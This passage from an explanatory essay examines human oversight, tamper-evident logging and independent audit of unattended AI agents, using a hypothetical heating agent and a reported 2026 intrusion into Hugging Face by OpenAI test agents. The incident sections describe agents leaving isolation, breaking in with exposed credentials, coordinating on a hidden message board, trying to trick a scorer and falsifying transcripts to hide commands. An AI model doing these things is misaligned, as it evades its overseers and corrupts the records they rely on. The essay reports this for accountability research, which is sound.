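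Article 26(2) requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, and authority requires more than a job title. A night supervisor with a stop button may hesitate to use it if every false alarm costs the company money and earns her a reprimand. A company that punishes reasonable false alarms is hardly meeting the requirement. Most organisations in the EY survey said they could halt an agent immediately, but this does not show whether a junior employee would dare to.

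The safe state is often the hardest condition to meet. Stopping a lift between floors is usually safe, but stopping the heating agent after it lowered the temperature might have left the radiators cold and the supplier's control tool connected. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a rollback needs a defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has taken irreversible actions. The housing company could have solved part of the problem with an ordinary thermostat that holds every block at a minimum temperature whenever the agent stops, but the supplier's contract would have been harder to undo. An automatic kill-switch has a different weakness, because somebody must specify in advance what should trigger it.

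### Whether people correct machines

All of this assumes that a person working under the right conditions will notice the machine's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested that assumption in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students perform a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it responded to 97%. When the aid recommended something that other, fully reliable instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The aid made them worse at watching the instruments, although they were students in a simulation and had little at stake.

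Training helps, but less than one might hope. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they misrated more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

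The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of biased AI systems in *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025). In the study, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The fair system reduced discrimination, but the professionals' own biases still influenced the outcome. On this evidence, human oversight does not make a biased system's decisions fair, and may add the overseer's prejudices to them.

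*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when people were worse at it. An overseer is therefore most useful when they know something the system does not. A caretaker who remembers that the pipes in one block froze last winter might be a better check on the heating agent than a software engineer who understands every line of its log.

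None of these experiments reproduces the overseer's position in the heating case. The radiologists had to consider each image and give an answer, whereas an overseer of an agent usually faces a stream of actions that go ahead unless she intervenes. This probably makes mistakes harder to catch, but the experiments do not show by how much. The best evidence from agents in use, Anthropic's data on its programming agent, shows that experienced users approve fewer actions by hand, but not how many errors they would have caught if they had not cut back.

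### The person who takes the blame

A human overseer who cannot prevent harm may still be useful to a company because that person can be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame the human nearest to an automated system for failures that person had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

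One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious errors, but she argues that accounts centred on pilot error leave out how automation had left the crew with little practice at flying manually and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

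Melanie Fink, a legal scholar, uses the term "liability sponge" for a related danger, that the overseer is there to absorb legal responsibility. Elish's term mainly concerns blame and Fink's concerns the law, but an employer could exploit the same person in both ways. Suppose the housing company had paid a supervisor to watch the agent all night. After the pipe burst, the log would show that the temperature change appeared on her screen at 3:12 and that she did not press stop. Anyone reading the log could easily overlook that the next action replaced the change on her screen seven seconds later.

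The crumple zone argument does not cover an overseer who had a clear alarm, enough time and a working stop button but went back to sleep, because she had real control and neglected it. An overseer who lacked those things has a partial defence under Article 26(2). She could reply that the company had to give her competence, training, authority and support, and that it failed to. Whether she or her employer pays the tenant is a separate question of liability law. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, also lists shifting all responsibility onto the user or human supervision as a threat.

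### Oversight of selected actions

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it never required 100 hours of review. Overseers need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A company could leave thermostat readings and plumbers' appointments to the agent and concentrate human review on contracts and large temperature changes. This answers the objection that oversight is arithmetically impossible. But proportionality also counts against unattended operation. Because the measures must match the level of autonomy, a company that gives its agent more freedom would seem to need stronger safeguards.

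A second reply is that people can review an action after the system has taken it. Article 14 covers reversing an output as well as overriding it, and people can only reverse what the system has already done. If the agent books the wrong plumber at two in the morning, a manager can cancel the appointment at eight. Daily review would also have limited the harm from a bad connection that caused trouble only on its third night, but it would not have helped the tenant, who needed someone within the hour.

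For actions like that, a company can still require human approval in advance. The AEPD's measures include human supervision of tools that could have a greater impact, checkpoints for human intervention, checks on whether actions are reversible, and hard limits on the number of steps an agent may take. The guidance covers only agents that process personal data, so much of what the heating agent did would fall outside it. A landlord could still adopt the same measures.

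The AEPD also refers to a "rule of 2". In Meta's October 2025 version, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it handles input from possibly untrustworthy sources, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If an agent needs all three, a person should approve its actions or there should be another reliable check. The heating agent had all three, since it read an offer from a stranger, controlled the heating of 2,000 flats, and could sign contracts and connect new tools. Under the rule, the housing company should have removed one of these properties or made the agent wait for a person's approval.

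Reviewing the offer, the connection and the change of temperature would have taken only four and a half minutes, at 90 seconds each, though the phone call in the night would have been annoying. The hard part is choosing beforehand which actions should trigger a review. A rule that covered only irreversible actions might have caught the contract but missed the change of temperature, which is reversible in itself. The rule of 2 would have caught the agent's dangerous combination of powers, but it does not identify which of the 4,000 actions should prompt the phone call.

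Companies can at least test whether their oversight works. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. It proposed requiring public agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. A housing company could run a similar check at little expense by placing harmless test cases among the flagged actions on ordinary nights, such as a fictitious order to cut the heat in an empty block, and counting how many the supervisor stops. The company would then learn how often its reviewer catches a harmful action, although Article 14 does not expressly require deployers to run such a test.

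## Identifying agents and recording what they do

A supervisor who takes a call at night and a judge who hears the tenant's claim two years later both depend on records, because neither saw what the agent did. Suppose the heating system's log contains the entry "03:12, block C, target temperature lowered to 12 degrees, user service-07". The entry is accurate, but the tenant's lawyer could not use it to establish which program made the change. Service-07 is a service account, a login for software rather than a person, and several programs may share it. The heating agent, the supplier's control tool or an old maintenance script could have lowered the temperature.

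To serve as evidence, an entry has to link the action to a particular agent, the version running at the time, the deployer, and the authority under which the agent acted. If the agent is missing, nobody knows whose software to examine. If the version is missing, an engineer may be unable to reproduce the event, because the provider may have since replaced the underlying model. The tenant knows her landlord, but without the deployer's name she would not know who ran the supplier's agent. A court also needs a record of the agent's authority to tell whether the agent followed or exceeded the manager's instructions.

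Many companies would struggle to make these links. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that machine identities, the accounts, keys and tokens that software uses to gain access, outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. It also gives a ratio as high as 144 to 1, so the counts are probably rough. The paper's observation about delegation matters more for the heating case. When one agent passes a task and its credentials to another, organisations rarely verify the handover cryptographically or assign responsibility for it.

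Agents can also leave records that identify the wrong person. Pattison and colleagues describe agents that work in a browser where the user is already logged in, which makes it hard for a website to tell the agent from the user. If the heating agent had accepted the offer through the manager's login, the supplier's records would show that the manager accepted it, even though the manager was asleep.

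### Identifiers, registers and signed authority

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that other parties can look up. They compared this with aviation, where an identifier picks out a single Boeing 747 and leads to information about others of the same type. An investigator could learn whom to investigate after an incident, and anyone affected could learn whom to contact to shut a system down. In the heating case, the supplier's agent would have presented its identifier with the offer. The log would have shown which two agents dealt with each other and who deployed them, but not necessarily whether the manager had allowed his agent to sign anything.

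Engineers are already building parts of this. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, which Kurtz and Krawiecka take as a sign that authoritative US standards are on the way. They recommend SPIFFE, an existing standard that gives each running program an identity others can check cryptographically. Under another protocol, Agent2Agent, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" listing its capabilities and how to authenticate it. With tools like these, the housing company's records could have shown that the supplier's program sent the connection request and that the heating agent had technical permission to accept it.

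In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. They propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register every AI system and tie it to at least one identified legal person. A digital legal document attached to the agent would set out what the agent may do, and software would check each act against that document before allowing it.

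For the heating agent, the register would have named the housing company. The attached document might have allowed repairs up to £500 but no contracts with new suppliers. The record would then show a refusal when the offer arrived. This would give a court much of what it needs. But Blycha and colleagues list parties outside the framework as one of its limits, and empirical validation as an open question. A supplier that never registered its agent would be in the same position as before, unless the law or the housing company's policy kept unregistered agents out. A clause requiring "reasonable care" is also far harder for software to check than a price cap.

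A narrower proposal leaves the agent free to plan as it likes and controls only its most consequential actions. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, starts from the way a doctor's prescription for a controlled drug depends on evidence from several independent sources. The agent has no power to carry out such an action itself and must go through four steps:

1. It declares the action it wants to take. A separate program, the hub, issues a random identifier for that request and lists the evidence required.
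2. The agent collects statements from independent sources. Each source signs its statement together with the identifier and an expiry time, so that the agent cannot forge it or reuse it for another request.
3. The hub checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, then applies a fixed rule to the facts. It refuses unless the rule permits the action.
4. If the rule permits it, the hub carries out the action or issues a narrow permission, and adds its decision to the log.

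Suppose the housing company had put cutting temperatures below 15 degrees on the list of controlled actions. The hub might have required a statement about the pipes from the maintenance database and one about the forecast from a weather service. The log would have contained both statements, the rule and the decision, and anyone with access could have checked the decision by applying the rule again. If the database showed that the pipes in that block had frozen the winter before, the hub would have refused the cut.

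Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several weaknesses. The organisation has to choose which actions to control, so if nobody had listed new tool connections, the agent could have connected the supplier's tool without any evidence. A signature proves that a source made a statement, but the statement may still be false, for example because the maintenance database is ten years out of date. An agent can also reach a harmful result through a series of steps that each satisfy the rules. The paper's proof of concept and worked examples show that the design is coherent but provide little evidence of how it would perform in an ordinary business.

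### What the AI Act requires companies to log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

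Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk obligations and would not bind the housing company if its agent falls outside the high-risk category.

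The condition about control could leave gaps. If the heating agent runs on the software firm's servers, the firm must keep its log and the housing company may have nothing to keep. The underlying model's output may be on the model company's servers, and the supplier has the records of its own tool. Anyone who wants the full record may have to ask several companies, some of which have no duty under these articles to keep any. Six months is also short for a personal injury claim. If the pipe burst in January and the tenant's lawyer wrote in September, both companies might lawfully have deleted the log, unless another rule required them to keep it.

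The level of detail the log needs is less clear. Henri Sirkkavaara, who develops an open-source logging tool, argues in *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, that agents need a record for every action. He gives the example of an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each action looks harmless alone, but the sequence is a familiar pattern of data theft. Remy Wehrung replies that nobody regulates banks by reviewing every keystroke, and that the first question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Sirkkavaara answers that banks do score every transaction automatically and send only a few to a person.

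Sirkkavaara's position has a practical advantage, although he has a product to promote and Article 12 refers to relevant events rather than to every action. Nobody knows on the night which events will turn out to be relevant. The supplier's offer looked like routine purchasing until the pipe burst. Recording everything also takes little storage. At two kilobytes an entry, 4,000 actions a night take up eight megabytes, or about three gigabytes a year.

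Technical standards should eventually settle some of this, since a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Nannini and colleagues identify two drafts on logging. One is prEN 18229-1, which also covers human oversight, and the other is ISO/IEC 24970, a supporting international standard devoted to AI system logging. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for the standards and decided that six of their most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a positive vote. Until the standards are final, a provider has to work from the wording of Article 12.

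### What a useful log contains

Answering the tenant's questions would require an action log with more information than the Act specifies. The table shows how such a log might record the connection of the supplier's tool.

| Field | Entry for the connection |
|---|---|
| Time and running number | 03:05, action 2,042 of the night |
| Agent | The identifier of this running copy of the heating agent |
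| Version | The agent's software release, its underlying model and the instructions in force |
| Deployer | The housing company, with a contact who can stop the agent |
| Authority | The manager's instruction, its limits and its expiry date |
| Trigger | The offer, with the identifier of the supplier's agent |
| Action and tool | Connects the supplier's control tool, with permission to change temperatures |
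| Result | Connection succeeds; the heating system's settings before and after |
| Human involvement | None; the agent did not ask for approval |
| Stated reason | "Supplier offers lower fuel use" |
| Link to the previous entry | A value calculated from all earlier entries |

The version field has to include the manager's instructions because changing one sentence in them can alter what an agent does as much as a new model can. The agent's stated reason needs its own field so that nobody mistakes it for an observed fact.

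### Making changes to the log visible

A company that expects a lawsuit may be tempted to edit its log. The value in the last row of the table makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any record into a short value, and a small change to the record produces a different value. In a hash chain, the value for each entry depends on the record and on the value before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

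Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are too long to work through by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. Each record is represented by a number. The function multiplies the previous value in the chain by 37, adds the record's number and keeps the last three digits. If the chain starts at 500 and the first record is 41, then 37 × 500 + 41 = 18,541, which gives 541. If the second record is 62, then 37 × 541 + 62 = 20,079, which gives 079.

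Suppose someone at the housing company falsifies the second entry to show that the agent gave the supplier's tool permission only to read temperatures. The edit changes the record's number from 62 to 26.

| Entry | Record | Number | Original value | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent accepts the offer | 41 | 541 | 541 |
| 2 | Agent connects the tool | 62, edited to 26 | 079 | 043 |
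| 3 | Agent lowers the heat | 17 | 940 | 608 |
| 4 | Sensor reports a pressure drop | 85 | 865 | 581 |

Entries 3 and 4 contain the same records as before, but their values have changed because each value depends on the one before it. With the toy function, a forger could hide the edit by also changing the third record to 349, which brings the value back to 940. A function like SHA-256 makes finding such a substitute practically impossible.

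The chain does not stop the housing company from recalculating every value after the edit and presenting a log that looks intact. To detect this, someone outside the company has to hold a copy of a value from before the edit. If the company had sent 865 to its insurer, the insurer would notice that the edited log ends in 581. A company that sends a value every hour could still rewrite any entries made since the last one.

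A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the log had never contained the connection, the three remaining entries would produce the correct values 541, 034 and 343. The best remedy is a second record that someone else keeps, such as the supplier's own log. Another is to make recording a condition of acting, as in Salfeld-Nebgen's design, where the hub carries out or permits controlled actions and logs each decision. As long as the hub works and cannot be bypassed, the agent cannot take a controlled action without leaving a record, but this protection does not cover actions outside the controlled list.

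### Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far of people reconstructing what unattended agents did. OpenAI gives most of the dates in a technical report published on 26 August. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. It meant to isolate the agents from the open internet and, according to its outside reviewers, from one another.

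Signs of trouble appeared in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages. An internal team observed some of this around 26 May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not have to stop. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that the agents had gained administrator access to the store, and they took it offline. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise then how significant the agents' message board was. The tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Better logs would not have solved this problem,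 because people had the information and misjudged it.

Agents reached the internet from 8 July and found publicly exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. They broke into parts of the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

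The two companies connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July. An alert the day before had led OpenAI's staff to an account at a third company where the agents had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on the incident on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

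Responders identified the source by comparing fragments from two companies' records, without help from any agent identifier. The agents had used other people's credentials, so a log based on credentials would have pointed to their owners. Inside OpenAI, many research workloads had shared a single credential for the package store until early July, so the credential alone could not show which agent had used it. Hugging Face could have used a register like AULA's to find out whom to call only if the agents had presented their registration while breaking in, or if OpenAI's network had attached an identifier to everything the agents sent.

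### What the August reports could establish

On the day OpenAI's report appeared, two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published an outside assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's premises and studied about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, along with a copy of the message board. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

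Even with this much data, the investigators had trouble telling the agents apart. The agents had named themselves, and until their third visit the investigators thought PHASEONE was a stage in a project rather than an agent. Companies could probably prevent this kind of mistake by assigning each agent an identifier before it starts work.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed those times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To check whether the records were complete, they picked 100 random messages and searched for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Resets of the agents' working environments had wiped some of the rest.

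Some agents had also tried to falsify the records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had made the transcript show one command while a different one ran. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They saw no agent succeed in editing a transcript or the message board afterwards, though they could not rule that out either. An action log is therefore safer if the agent cannot write to it or change it. A hash chain alone does not guarantee this, and it would have preserved any false entries the agents wrote.

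The agents' motive looked different as the investigators read more. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had searched Hugging Face for answers that would let them pass the test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most had wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's report still describes agents that expected Hugging Face to host solutions. Each account may be true of some agents, but a court ruling in July would probably have accepted the simpler one, that they were looking for answers.

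Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to review only the period from 7 to 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but the investigators confirm that virtually all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI says it used outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but the account of the missed warnings in May and June still depends largely on OpenAI's own statements.

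### Objections to relying on logs

Records of what agents do can be too long for people to read. Most of the Hugging Face transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (pieces of words). If each had only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

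Much of this difficulty comes from having to search free text. If the log had separate fields, the housing company could search for every new connection that no person had approved, and might get one result out of 4,000. An auditor could also read a sample. Neither method helps much when investigators do not yet know what they are looking for, as happened at OpenAI.

A more serious objection is that the party under suspicion usually holds the log. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, Wijk and colleagues could request data from OpenAI but had no direct access to its systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it cut nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they admit that some drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. A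 commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if necessary.

In OpenAI's defence, it invited the investigators back twice and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300 after they pointed out gaps. But it did this voluntarily. California sued the company on 16 November, and Blycha and colleagues report that the complaint covers the Hugging Face incident, so the next company in this position may follow more cautious legal advice. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. A landlord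 could protect itself more simply by sending hash values of its log to an outsider every few minutes. This would prove that it had not changed the log since sending them, but not that the log was complete.

Even a complete and genuine log may mislead if it relies on the agent's own explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are old, and the rates may not hold for newer ones. But if the heating agent wrote that it had lowered the heat to save fuel, a court should not assume that this was the cause, because a line hidden in the supplier's offer might have prompted it.

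Stated reasoning can still be useful evidence alongside other records. The agents at OpenAI wrote that they had to disguise their cheating because the scorer would read their transcripts. The scorer ran no such check, but this false belief explains why the agents worked so hard to falsify records. Greenblatt (2026), in a separate summary of the investigation, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Investigators could draw these conclusions because they compared what the agents wrote with what the agents did and how the test worked. For the heating agent, investigators could make a similar comparison by rerunning the same version with and without the supplier's message, but only if the log identifies the version and preserves the message.

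Detailed logs also create a privacy risk for the people they are meant to protect. Heating records can reveal when a tenant goes to bed or leaves for a week, and data protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data. Because deleting an entry would break the chain, the housing company could store the personal details separately and put only their hash value in the chain. It could then erase the details and leave the chain intact. It would have to add a random number to each record before hashing it and erase that number too, since otherwise anyone could hash every plausible temperature until one matched the stored value.

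Companies will also object that logs expose trade secrets. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the internal model. The report was still useful because the investigators had read the unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises before deciding what to publish. Courts can similarly order a company to disclose evidence under conditions that protect confidential material. The housing company has a weaker claim to secrecy than OpenAI, since records of when an agent turned down the heat and which instruction allowed it to do so reveal very little about how the software was built.

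## Independent audit

The housing company could keep a perfect log for years without noticing that its agent signs contracts with strangers, because nobody reads the log. An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone who did not build or run it. A software firm that tests its own agent is therefore not auditing it. A consultant who watches the agent for a week and reports a good impression is not auditing it either, unless the consultant also states what the agent should have done.

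### Procedures, models and logs

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes audits of the organisation that develops a model, of the model itself, and of the applications that firms build on it. When an application runs unattended, its log is the most useful thing to examine. The table applies this division to the heating case.

| Object of the audit | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor might have found |
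|---|---|---|
| The organisation's procedures | Internal documents, interviews with staff, examples of past decisions | No rule required approval for a new supplier |
| The model or agent | The exact version in use, with its tools and instructions, in a test copy of the heating system | The agent accepts a persuasive offer from a fictitious supplier |
| The log of deployed use | The complete log, the right to choose which entries to read, and someone else's records for comparison | The agent had already connected other outside tools on earlier nights |

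Only a log audit examines unattended operation directly. Procedures record what people planned, and a test shows how the agent behaves in an arranged situation. But a log audit comes after the event, whereas an auditor can examine procedures and run tests before the agent starts work. A log audit could have helped the tenant only if an auditor had read the logs from earlier nights and found the pattern before the pipe burst.

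People disagree about how much access a model audit needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send queries and read answers will miss problems they could find with access to the model's internals, training data and documentation. That seems right for a company like OpenAI, but a landlord's auditor could learn a good deal from the log and the manager's instructions without seeing the underlying model.

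### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor picks *n* actions at random from the log and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The heating agent takes 4,000 actions a night, or 1.46 million a year, so even a low violation rate could mean many violations.

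| Clean actions read | Upper bound on the rate | Violations a year at that rate | Reading time at 90 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 14,600 | 7.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,460 | 75 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 146 | 750 hours |
| 4,380,000 | 1 in 1,460,000 | 1 | 109,500 hours |

An auditor would need about 19 weeks of full-time work to read 30,000 actions, and even if they found no violations, the result would still be compatible with 146 violations a year. Reducing that figure to one would take three years of logs with no violations. Finding a single violation among the 30,000 actions would raise the upper bound on the violation rate to about 1 in 6,300. If the auditor recognises only half of the violations in the sample, the bound doubles, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that people miss a substantial share.

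The calculation assumes that the log is complete. If a tenth of the heating agent's actions were missing, the overall violation rate could be about 10% even if a sample of the logged actions contained no violations, because every missing action might be one. The Hugging Face investigators faced a gap close to this size.

The calculation also assumes that the actions are independent. Picking single entries at random from a finished log largely satisfies this assumption, but an auditor can seldom judge an agent's action by itself. Connecting the supplier's tool, for example, looks harmless unless the auditor also reads the offer before it and the temperature change after it. The auditor would therefore want to read whole nights, but violations within one night often share a cause, so the actions in that night are not independent. Thirty thousand actions fill only seven and a half nights. After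 seven nights without a violation, the auditor could not rule out that about 35% of nights contain one. Showing that fewer than one night in 100 contains a violation would take about 300 nights without one.

Agents most clearly violate the assumption that behaviour stays the same. A clean sample from January is evidence about the agent as it ran in January, but its model, instructions or tools may have changed since. If the provider updated the model every four weeks, the agent would take 112,000 actions between updates, and the auditor would have to read more than a quarter of them each time to reach the same bound.

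Auditors can use their hours better by reading the dangerous actions first. If 40 actions a night involve contracts, new connections or large temperature changes, that makes 14,600 a year, and an auditor could read every one in 365 hours, leaving no sampling error for those actions. Some dangerous actions may be wrongly classed as harmless, so it would be sensible to spend the remaining hours on a random sample of the actions in that class.

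### Illinois requires audits and California registers auditors

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same thresholds as California's frontier law, including annual revenue above $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers above these thresholds must hire a third-party auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. Daniel Didech, an Illinois legislator quoted by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, expected small specialist firms and large international accounting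 firms to do the audits.

The company under audit largely sets the criteria. The Act requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it, but lets them choose the thresholds and safeguards. The auditor then checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements and kept its own commitments. Catastrophic risk means a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A burst pipe that injures one tenant is far below that scale. The definition covers cyberattacks and some acts that would be crimes if a human committed them, where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

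The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials also receive a redacted copy. An unfavourable report is not itself an offence, but a developer that fails to commission the audit or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Three million dollars is at most 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

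California has chosen to regulate the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 in September 2026, along with SB 813, which concerns organisations that verify AI systems, according to CIO Dive. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) creates a public registry by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. AB 1405 does not itself require any company to commission an audit.

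Registered auditors may not review their own work or have business ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not negotiate for a job with the company while taking part in its audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and they must tell the company what they could not assess. The report goes to the company, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it. If the company fails the audit, the consequences depend on which other law it broke. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration, after notice and a chance to correct the violation.

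### Voluntary audits at the AI laboratories

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external party assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", so it judges the company mostly against the company's own intentions.

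Each company chooses its own auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet and develop standards. The results go to the board committee, which is supposed to see that the company fixes any problems, but the accord contains no penalty for failing to do so. Krishnan reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal objected at the Senate hearing on 30 September that companies could stop being "morally bound". Still, because directors receive an outsider's findings, they would find it harder to claim later that they had not known about the problems.

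Earlier in September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised more than this by committing to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for an extended period. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its own risk assessments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic gave up any right to block publication. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need permission to publish.

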